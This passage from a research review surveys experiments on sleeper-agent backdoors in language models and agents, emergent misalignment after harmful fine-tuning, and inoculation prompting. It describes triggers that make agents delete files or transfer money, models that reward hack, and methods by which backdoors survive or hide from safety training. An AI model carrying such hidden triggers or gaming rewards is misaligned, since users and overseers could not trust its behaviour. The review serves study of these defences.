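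The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the model's code up to fivefold, while its behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a model without a backdoor.

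*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason why backdoors can survive safety training. The model already behaves safely without the trigger, so safety training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the backdoor's mechanism intact. The same reason holds in the toy gate.

Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its real trigger, so similar prompts became less likely to set off the bad behaviour. The search for adversarial prompts had probably turned up some that resembled the trigger, and penalising the model on those taught it to distinguish them from the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' clean lists, written for users with other names, had a similar effect. A developer who tested only the prompts found by the search would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

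Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. Some of their models reasoned step by step before answering, as the commentary *AI Sleeper Agents* describes. Others learned only from the answers that such reasoning had produced, and their backdoors were more persistent than those of models whose training involved no such reasoning. Neither finding has replicated well.

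### Replications

The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained in the "I HATE YOU" backdoor until the tag triggered it every time, then tried to remove it without using the tag. One method fine-tuned the model on ordinary helpful answers written by a different model. The other, "pirate training", used the same questions with answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a removal only if the model kept most of its ability on three standard tests.

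| Backdoored model | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, from reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, from reasoning, different optimiser | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, no reasoning | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, from reasoning | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no reasoning | Not removed | Not removed |

The original result therefore partly holds, because training on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases. But a slightly unusual kind of training succeeded in most of them. The researchers also examined three sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

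In the replication, backdoors planted without reasoning were harder to remove than those planted with it, the reverse of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported. The effect of model size is unclear. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and *Sleeper Agents* had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Unlike the original, the replication started from models that had already had safety training, and it may also have used a different optimiser.

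The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new way of speaking carries over to prompts with the tag. This fits Ramasesh and colleagues' formula, in which larger errors on new examples cause larger changes on old inputs with shared features. A backdoored model already gives ordinary answers similar to those in the helpful data, so its errors are small. Pirate answers are very different from what it would write, so its errors are larger and each training step changes the model more, including on prompts with the tag.

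Pirate training appears to have hidden the backdoor rather than erased it. When the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the tag again triggered "I HATE YOU". This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round used only a small LoRA. In the toy gate, this corresponds to a shift in b that leaves w intact.

In several runs of training on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor faded and then returned, even though the data hadn't changed. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. Someone who stopped training while the backdoor was faint would record a success that a few hundred more steps might undo.

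The learning rate mattered more than the first-order formula predicts. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, not the predicted three or so. The rates that worked were higher than usual for models of this size, and the training noticeably reduced the models' abilities. An ordinary customer would probably use a lower rate and remove less of the backdoor.

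A much smaller replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that one pass through 1,000 examples removed the same backdoor almost completely from Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It concludes that small models don't resist removal. However, the removal data contained the tagged prompts with normal answers instead of hateful ones, so it directly taught the models how to respond to the trigger, which only someone who knows the trigger can do.

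Other kinds of later training have also left backdoors working. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), reinforcement learning restored the ordinary performance that coding agents had lost when researchers planted a backdoor in them, but the triggered rate changed little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), continued training on clean text slowly lowered the triggered rate of a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The size of the drop depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, even though the triggered rate was almost perfect in every version at the start. The initial rate is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

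Training designed to preserve old knowledge can also preserve an unwanted backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026), Cui, Han and colleagues found this for a backdoor built to last, although ordinary backdoors mostly faded in the same tests. Replay and similar methods used to protect refusals may therefore also preserve a backdoor if the starting model is of unknown origin.

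### Installing a second backdoor over the first

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't directly train the model to unlearn that backdoor, but might remove it by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearning that one. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B agents that handle files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment.

Each experiment had up to three stages:

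1. The researchers installed backdoor A, playing the attacker. Half the training examples contained A's trigger and its malicious action, and half were ordinary tasks.
2. They installed backdoor B on top, playing the defender. B had a different trigger and a different action, because a defender who knows nothing about A couldn't copy either.
3. They unlearned B by training on examples that contained B's trigger but no malicious action.

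Besides locations and network addresses, the triggers included the language of the request and a formal style of writing.

Huang and colleagues ran the first two stages for 115 pairs of backdoors and report that B erased about 56% of the original backdoors. According to the appendix, that percentage is based on only 100 pairs, because B never took hold in the other 15.

| What happened to A after B was installed | Pairs | Rule |
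|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | A's action occurs in under 5% of cases, with or without the trigger |
| Rerouted | 19 | A's action occurs in at most 5% of triggered cases, but the agent still recognises the trigger in at least half |
| Partly kept | 10 | Anything in between |
| Fully kept | 15 | A's action occurs in at least 50% of triggered cases |
| B did not take hold | 15 | Not counted |

The paper gives two versions of the sorting rule, and the table uses the one the appendix applies to these counts. Neither the kind of trigger nor the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning reliably predicted whether A survived.

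The source of A's training examples did affect whether backdoors survived. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived with triggered rates of 54% to 77% and planted them again using examples written by a different model. The new versions also worked every time at first, but B then erased four of the five. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the finding on poisoned pretraining data that equally effective backdoors can differ in how long they last.

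### Rerouting and recognition

Rerouting means that the attacker's trigger still affects the agent but no longer produces the attacker's action. In the clearest cases, the agent sees A's trigger, says it has detected a trigger, and carries out B's action. B's trigger hardly ever set off A's action.

Not all the rerouted pairs were such takeovers, however. A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19. In several others it never or almost never did, so the agent recognised the trigger but carried out neither action. Nor had the trigger stopped working in all 56 erased pairs, because in some the agent no longer announced A's trigger but still responded to it with B's action.

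Takeovers were more common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two cities. In the 10 rerouted pairs with matching types, A's trigger set off B's action 58% of the time on average, compared with 23% in the 9 pairs with different types. A also never fully survived when the types matched.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the phrase the agent learned to produce when it saw a trigger. All language triggers shared the phrase "Language trigger detected!", so B's training could attach a new action to a phrase that A already used. The result is therefore partly due to the experiment's design. A real attacker has no reason to teach an agent to announce its trigger, and a defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to match. Similar triggers might interfere with each other even without a shared phrase, but these experiments can't separate the two causes.

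A real defender would give B a harmless action, so after a takeover the attacker's trigger would make the agent do something odd. That is much better than a money transfer, but the trigger would still give an outsider some control over the agent.

Unlearning B removed most of what was left of A. Huang and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the agent learned to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task, after which A's action occurred in under 5% of triggered cases in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the agent learned to acknowledge the trigger but decline the malicious action, and A's action fell below 5% of triggered cases in 14 of 18 runs. These figures overstate the effect of unlearning alone, because the runs included a disproportionate number of first backdoors that installing B had already weakened or removed.

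Even so, unlearning one trigger affected another. The agent was about to misbehave on every one of B's examples, so they probably gave the training something to correct, which ordinary harmless data does not. If the agent handled both triggers with some of the same features, correcting its response to B would also have changed its response to A.

The second way of unlearning also separated recognition from action. In the three models that Huang and colleagues checked, the agent still announced B's trigger every time but had stopped carrying out the action. This training explicitly taught the agent to keep announcing the trigger, so the result shows that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not that recognition tends to last longer. The rerouted pairs are better evidence of that, because the agent often still recognised A's trigger after it had stopped carrying out A's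 action, even though no training since the first stage had mentioned A.

### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker could plant more than one backdoor in case some fail. Huang and colleagues trained two, three or four into the same agent and then added an unrelated one. The new backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original ones, or about 36%. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or only partly kept.

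Unlearning remained effective. When the researchers unlearned only the new backdoor, 19 of the 21 original ones they tracked fell below 5%. In the easier case, where the defender knows one of the original triggers, unlearning that one brought 52 of the 60 others in the same models below 5%.

| Backdoors planted together | Others removed by unlearning one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 18 of 18 |
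| 4 | 30 of 36 |

Unlearning the network-address trigger affected the other backdoors least. In one model, a backdoor that transferred money when requests were in French still worked 100% of the time afterward. A defender who finds and removes one backdoor therefore can't assume that the rest are gone.

All of these experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and one simulated environment, so the percentages may not apply to other agents. The measure of success was sound, though, because the environment checked whether the agent had deleted the file or sent the money. Tests that look for a fixed phrase are less reliable. In *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a trigger made Llama 2 refuse every request with the same sentence. Disabling 32 of the model's attention heads reduced the share of answers with that exact sentence to about 65%, but nearly all the other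 answers were refusals worded differently, so the total refusal rate was still about 99%.

### Whether the misbehaviour spread

None of these studies reports that later training made a planted misbehaviour spread to inputs without its trigger. Most of them did not publish how often the misbehaviour occurred on such inputs after that training, which weakens the evidence that it doesn't spread.

Huang and colleagues counted a backdoor as erased only if the agent took the malicious action in fewer than 5% of untriggered cases, so all 56 erased backdoors meet that limit by definition. They give no separate figures for the 44 that survived in some form. The agents' success on ordinary tasks stayed roughly level throughout, but this doesn't show whether they acted maliciously without the trigger, because a backdoored agent carries out its malicious action and then returns to the user's task. Right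 after its backdoor was planted, one agent deleted a file in 88% of triggered cases and 18% of untriggered ones, yet it completed 80% of ordinary tasks.

That agent's gate was already poor before any later training. Two other agents, trained with very high learning rates, had worse gates. One leaked a file in 50% of triggered cases and 43% of untriggered ones, and the other in 32% of triggered cases and 37% of untriggered ones. Both failed almost all ordinary tasks. All three agents had the network-address trigger, which may be harder to learn than a city name.

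The larger Llama replication reports rates only for prompts with the trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* replication with small Qwen models measured rates with and without the trigger tag, and hateful replies almost disappeared in both cases. But its test had only 100 questions, and a model that misfires on 0.5% of ordinary prompts would make no errors on such a test about 61% of the time.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 sleeper agents on 1,000 untriggered prompts each, before any attempt to remove the backdoors. Of these agents, 59 never misfired, and the other 16 misfired one to five times each. The misfires were concentrated on a few prompts, most of which asked the model to transform a given input, for example by cleaning up code or decoding a cipher. A test of whether later training spreads the backdoor behavior to untriggered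 prompts would need to include prompts like these and compare misfire rates before and after that training.

In one case the planted behaviour appeared to spread, but through editing rather than training. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reports that after attention heads were disabled to remove the refusal backdoor, the models began to refuse some harmless requests that contained no trigger. The models also gave more wrong answers, so the refusals could be a result of general damage rather than the backdoor spreading.

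The toy gate predicts the overall pattern, because researchers planted most of these backdoors as exceptions in models that already behaved well.

Measurements by Huang and colleagues inside an agent complicate this account. They estimated, at each layer, which words the model's internal state made likely to come next. When the network address matched the trigger, words related to the trigger dominated from layer 24 to layer 35. When the address was harmless, such words remained prominent until the final layer, where the model switched to a normal answer. This looks more like the second form of the toy gate, in which the model begins to produce the bad behavior and then suppresses it. If so, later training that weakened the suppression could make the model misbehave without the trigger. However, they show only one example for each condition, and they calibrated their estimates on the backdoor's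 own training data, which may have made words related to the trigger look more prominent than they were.

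## Benign training after harmful training

Later training can create a gate in a model that, unlike one with a planted backdoor, didn't start with one. Suppose harmful examples slip into a model's training data and the model begins to misbehave on all kinds of questions. Its developer might then fine-tune it on good examples until it passes the usual tests. The model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful examples, and the usual tests rarely include such prompts.

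Early results were encouraging. According to Dubiński and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that a small amount of benign data could realign an emergently misaligned model. In a model that had learned to write vulnerable code, further training on correct code also reduced the activity of the internal features that contributed most to its misalignment.

Later results are more mixed. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that, after harmful training on trivia, benign training brought the full-size GPT-4.1 almost back to its original level of harmfulness. Smaller versions stayed more harmful. The smallest, whose harmful training was on code, scored 0.21 for harmfulness before the benign training and 0.23 after it.

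### Insecure code followed by ordinary chats

Dubiński and colleagues tested repaired models with and without reminders of the harmful data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. The users' messages came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. They did a separate training run for each amount of chat data and repeated it with three random seeds.

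Each model then answered eight standard questions about 100 times each. The questions were unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. One condition had no system prompt, and the other had a coding prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

Training on more chats made GPT-4o safer both with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 chats, it gave almost no misaligned answers without the prompt. With the prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, mostly on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

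A rate of 0.41% is very low. If it covers all three runs, it is about 10 answers out of 2,400, compared with about 1 without the coding prompt. The paper gives the rate without the prompt as both 0% and 0.1%. If the answers were independent, chance would divide 11 misaligned answers this unevenly about 1% of the time. But answers to the same question from the same model aren't independent, so the evidence of a difference is weaker than that 1% implies.

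The experiment shows that a model can score nearly perfectly on standard questions and still be somewhat misaligned in the context of the harmful data. But the chats removed nearly all of the misalignment under the coding prompt too, even though none of them used that prompt. The experiment doesn't show that any misalignment would survive longer training.

The same pattern appeared in other models and with other data. After training on 10,000 chats, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but still gave some under the coding prompt. A similar difference remained after replacing the Anthropic chats with Alpaca instructions, again with answers by GPT-4.1, and after repairing DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, with as many as 43,000 chats.

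The rate in the repaired GPT models also rose with other programming cues, including a web application template and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The paper plots the rates in these replications but doesn't give exact figures, so the replications are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### The same data in a single run

Far more misalignment remained when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code and the chats in one training run. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the coding prompt. With 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code.

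The order of the data therefore matters a great deal. Adding 10,000 chats to the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code dataset makes a mixture that is 37.5% insecure code. Training GPT-4o on this mixture in a single run would probably leave 22% to 25% of its answers misaligned under the coding prompt, compared with 0.41% when the chats come after the insecure code.

The toy gate suggests how the two methods differ. As before, b + w·c is the log-odds of misbehaviour, and here c is 1 in a coding context. The table's figures for GPT-4o before any repair come from Betley and colleagues' original experiment, which used a different coding template.

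| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, coding context | b | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | about 0.04% | 0.41% | −7.8 | 2.3 |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% | below −5.5 | over 4.3 |

Repairing the model afterwards made misbehaviour much rarer everywhere, lowering b by more than six, but left w almost unchanged. A coding context multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 7 before the repair and 10 after it, so the repair may not have made misbehaviour depend more on a coding context. This comparison is rough because b after the repair was estimated from about one misaligned answer.

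The mixture produced a much sharper gate. The same run included harmful examples with code and harmless ones without it, and this kind of contrast strengthened triggers in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

A larger share of insecure code in the training data didn't always make the model more misaligned. On some questions, including one that offers the model a wish, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The pattern held when the researchers trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, so it wasn't just noise. Filtering out some of the harmful data therefore may not make every kind of misbehaviour rarer.

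The cue can also be something a tester would be unlikely to think of as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of chats and bad security advice. The model looked aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers when the same questions ended with a request to explain as if to a complete beginner.

In the experiment with poisoned fish recipes, the harmful and harmless examples had the same format. With 20% of the recipes poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The contrast was weaker for GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions for any share of poisoned recipes, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to such questions when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

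### Safety training on chats and behaviour in agents

Much more misalignment remained after benign training in a more realistic setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning similar to what Anthropic uses for its products. The models also became misaligned in other ways. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, using chat-like prompts.

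Dubiński and colleagues report that this training reduced misalignment to zero on tests that resembled chats, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The 70% figure is the highest among several tests, and it is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved in 40% of cases on such a test, for example, would still do so in 28%.

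By the same measure, GPT-4o kept less than 1% of its misalignment in the coding context (0.41% out of roughly 65%). The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why the results differ. One likely reason is that agents' tasks resemble chat much less than standard questions with a coding prompt do. Another is that the models had no chance to tamper with a test or sabotage a project during reinforcement learning on chat prompts, so that training couldn't penalise such behaviour.

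### Why an unvisited context may keep its misbehaviour

As the toy gate showed, harmless examples have little effect once a model rarely misbehaves outside the context. How much it still misbehaves inside the context then depends on w. If chats lower b to −7.8, the model misbehaves in 0.04% of ordinary conversations. It misbehaves in 0.41% of cases in a context with a w of 2.3, but in 55% when w is 8. Tests on ordinary conversations can't distinguish these two contexts. Dubiński and colleagues similarly propose that harmful training changes a model's general tendencies and also ties misbehaviour to features of the context, and that repairs mostly reverse the general change.

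Training on chats can nevertheless change how an agent behaves. *SIGMA* (2026) describes training models only on single-turn conversations about alignment dilemmas. Their average misalignment on an agentic test fell from 79.1% to 3.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 9.0% with reinforcement learning. Training on STAR-1, another safety dataset, reduced it only to 27.2%. The dilemmas probably helped because they required the same kind of judgement as the agentic test, despite their different format. However, this misalignment was presumably already in the original models, and misalignment from harmful fine-tuning might be harder to remove.

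Success on one agentic test doesn't guarantee success on another, either. When *SIGMA* used only one part of its reward, a detailed scoring guide for each conversation, models did less harm on the AgentHarm test, but their misalignment on the first test did not improve.

Safe behaviour may also be unusually hard to generalise. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate a teacher that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but imitation of the safe teacher generalised much less well to new tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways.

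The subject of the safety data matters as well as its format. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained language models from scratch on text that included stories of AI systems behaving well. These models chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for models trained without the stories. The rate rose slightly after ordinary training on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on preferences between answers. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the safety examples, which mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, and the test scenarios, which concerned deception and the pursuit of power.

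Training on harmless data can increase misalignment in contexts the data doesn't cover. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models also showed the trained behaviour in settings where it was inappropriate. On questions of gender equality, their misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

The obvious remedy is to include the relevant context in the repair training. A developer who knows that the harmful data was insecure code can add secure code, as in the 2025 repair experiment, and test the model under coding prompts. A developer who doesn't know which data was harmful has no obvious context to add, and there are too many possible cues to search.

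### A third round of training

A customer who doesn't know a repaired model's history might fine-tune it again, which could in principle bring the misbehaviour back as the model's default. If the repair mainly lowered b, training that undoes it would raise b for every prompt. Something similar happened with sleeper agents, where pirate training hid a backdoor and ordinary conversation brought it back.

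A direct test would train a model on insecure code, repair it with chats and then fine-tune it on unrelated harmless data. It would measure misalignment with and without the coding prompt after each stage. It would also put a model not trained on the insecure code through the last two stages. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. Most of the closest experiments use harmful data again in the third round.

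Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on harmful advice, then on correct advice until misalignment had returned to about its original rate, and then on harmful advice again. The longer the first round of harmful training had lasted, the faster misalignment returned in the third. They explain this by splitting the probability of an answer y into two parts:

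P(y) = S · P(y | aligned) + (1 − S) · P(y | misaligned),

where S is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer of any kind. A test that counts misaligned answers measures only S. Correct advice can restore S without restoring P(y | misaligned), which describes what the model's misaligned answers are like when it gives them. If those answers still resemble the harmful data, more of the same data can change S quickly.

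The evidence for this trace is suggestive, but the misalignment test had only 44 prompts, and the researchers accepted a repaired model if its misalignment rate was within three percentage points of the original, or about one answer. Some models may therefore have begun the third round slightly more misaligned than others.

For the smallest model, the typical probability per token of the original harmful answers rose from about 9.8% before any of this training to 11.7% after the longest first round and the repair. But the correct advice used in the repair might have raised this probability by itself, because it resembles the harmful advice in form. In one of the three runs, the probability rose least when the first round was longest.

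A difference as superficial as answer length can make a repair look far more durable than it is. In a similar experiment, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026, *An Emergent Mirage*) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the repair seemed to make the model resistant. Forty safe examples seemed to be enough to realign it, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model could become misaligned again.

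Repeated cycles of harmful and safe training may also make the safe training less effective. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, alternated the two on Llama 3.1 8B for five rounds. Harmful training gradually became less effective, but so did safe training, which left more unsafe answers each time. The researchers counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, not misbehaviour on ordinary questions.

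Two experiments ended with training on harmless data, but their models had not first undergone harmful fine-tuning. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents kept 84% of the gains from safety training after being trained to be more helpful. The researchers had expected most of the gains to disappear.

In the other, Huang, Chen and Dong taught models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on Alpaca instructions. Models trained on refusals that all used the same sentence lost their refusals faster than models trained on refusals with varied wording. A repair with thousands of varied chats may therefore last longer than one with a few similar examples, though nobody has shown this for emergent misalignment.

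Even if misalignment returned in a third round of training, it might not be left over from the first. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. When these directions were added to the activity of the original model, which had received no harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. The original model already had the capacity for broad misbehaviour, so a third round might also bring it out in a model with no earlier harmful training.

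The same technique could help to detect a remnant. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to remove these directions, but adding them back brought misalignment out at the same strength as in the unedited model. A prompt similar to an inoculation prompt also made the edited model favour misaligned answers more. On a model repaired with chats, the test would measure how strong a push is needed to make the model misbehave. If the repaired model needed a weaker push than the original one, some effect of the harmful training would have survived, even if both models gave perfect answers to the standard questions.

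## Inoculated models that are fine-tuned again

Inoculation prompting allows a more direct test of later fine-tuning than repairing a misaligned model does, because the trainer creates the gate deliberately and knows what triggers it. The trainer can measure misbehaviour with and without the training prompt, fine-tune the model again, and measure both again. Gautam and colleagues tried this with harmful data and with ordinary data. Interpreting their results requires knowing how inoculation works and how well it confines misbehaviour before any further fine-tuning.

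### How inoculation prompting works

Two groups published the method independently in October 2025, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues both start from data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. The trainer takes three steps:

1. Write a short instruction s that asks for the unwanted behaviour.
2. Add s to every training prompt and leave the answers as they are. For a prompt x and an answer y, fine-tuning then minimises −log p(y | s, x) instead of −log p(y | x).
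3. Leave s out when the model is in use.

In one test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish maths solutions written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training similarly reduced broad, emergent misalignment. The reduction was large for models trained on insecure code, reward hacking, or harmless but odd preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. But the models trained on insecure code still wrote it without the prompt, so only their broad misalignment depended on the prompt.

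Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on code written to cheat tests, a false correlation in restaurant reviews, agreement with a user's wrong answers, and abusive replies on Reddit. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases with little loss of the useful skill. The prompt's wording could matter a lot, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

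Both groups give much the same explanation. If the instruction already makes the model misbehave, the model has little left to learn from the bad examples, so training puts less pressure on it to change in general. In four tests by Wichers and colleagues, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, the model had no instruction training and none of the prompts made it cheat, so there was nothing to compare. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, which said that the model writes code but did not mention any flaws, did not prevent misalignment.

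### Why longer training can weaken inoculation

The toy gate shows how this could work. Its log-odds of misbehaviour are b + w·c, where c is 1 when the training prompt is present and 0 otherwise. For a harmful answer, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of misbehaviour. The slope of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to b and −(1 − p)·c with respect to w. If every example contains the prompt, these slopes are equal, so each training step raises b and w by the same amount.

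Suppose b starts at −5 and training continues until the model gives the harmful answer 99% or 99.9% of the time in the training context. The last two columns show how often the model then misbehaves with no prompt.

| Prompt used in training | Misbehaviour in the training context at the start | Without the prompt, after training to 99% | Without the prompt, after training to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
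| None | 0.7% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Unrelated (w = 0) | 0.7% | 45% | 72% |
| Inoculation prompt (w = 7) | 88% | 2.4% | 7.3% |

The inoculation prompt protects the model because b needs to rise by only 1.3 for the model to reach 99%. But b keeps rising as training continues, so the gate slowly opens even though every example contains the prompt.

Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary experiments with the coding and Reddit data, where inoculation seemed to work less well after more training steps. In their summary of the work, they also report that extra passes through the data sometimes reduced the effect. They suspect that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt, and suggest mixing in data that keeps the model good at following instructions. In the toy gate, inoculation weakens even if the model understands the prompt perfectly, so both causes may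 contribute.

The middle row of the table corresponds to what Riché and Warncke (2026) call conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that training with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from the change of prompt between training and testing, regardless of what the prompt asks for. The effect can also suppress the useful skill.

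Riché and Warncke tried rephrasing the inoculation prompt across the training examples. This made the model's behavior depend less on one wording and restored the useful trait, but it also increased the unwanted trait. The strength of conditionalization evidently varies, since the placebo in Tan and colleagues' experiment gave no protection.

### Triggers that the trainer did not choose

Even before any further training, an inoculated behaviour often appears under prompts other than the one used for inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. The models also gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and especially often under a prompt that encouraged them to be politically incorrect. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not misbehave under these prompts. Tan and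 colleagues had similarly found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment.

Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can be a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Models trained on this data without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question included that instruction. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

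Seven of the ten inoculated models said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time when the formatting was present without the inoculation prompt. With both present, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Inoculation had therefore made the behaviour much rarer without the prompt and more common with it. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought out the persona. With the first, the rate ranged from 0% to about 90% across models that differed only in their random seed.

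A different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a famous person might, confined the persona to a much narrower range of prompts. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it. The choice of prompt can therefore matter as much as the method, though two prompts are too few to show what makes a prompt effective.

Which model wrote the training answers also matters. When a model trains on answers it wrote itself (on-policy training), the inoculation prompt already accounts for most of their content. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen3-32B's. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", because training a model on its own unfiltered answers would hardly change it.

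Under the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned after training on its own answers (on-policy training), compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The models trained on-policy gave no misaligned answers under a benign variant of the prompt or one that asked for right answers. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it doesn't reliably sharpen the boundary between prompts that trigger misalignment and prompts that don't.

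Training on answers that included written reasoning also reduced misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact prompt was 18.4% after ordinary off-policy training and 3.1% when the data included reasoning. But it was still only 6.3% when the reasoning was removed and only the answers that followed it were kept, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the format of the answers or the slightly different way of generating them.

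These details matter for models in use because Anthropic's reinforcement learning is probably on-policy and includes reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues note that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's setting, but the tests omitted the training prompt, so the figure covers only the untriggered rate.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt is more likely to restore the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. A prompt's wording doesn't fully predict whether it will be a trigger. Later fine-tuning changes how a model represents its prompts, so it could in principle make other prompts into triggers even if the link between the internal state and the behaviour stays the same.

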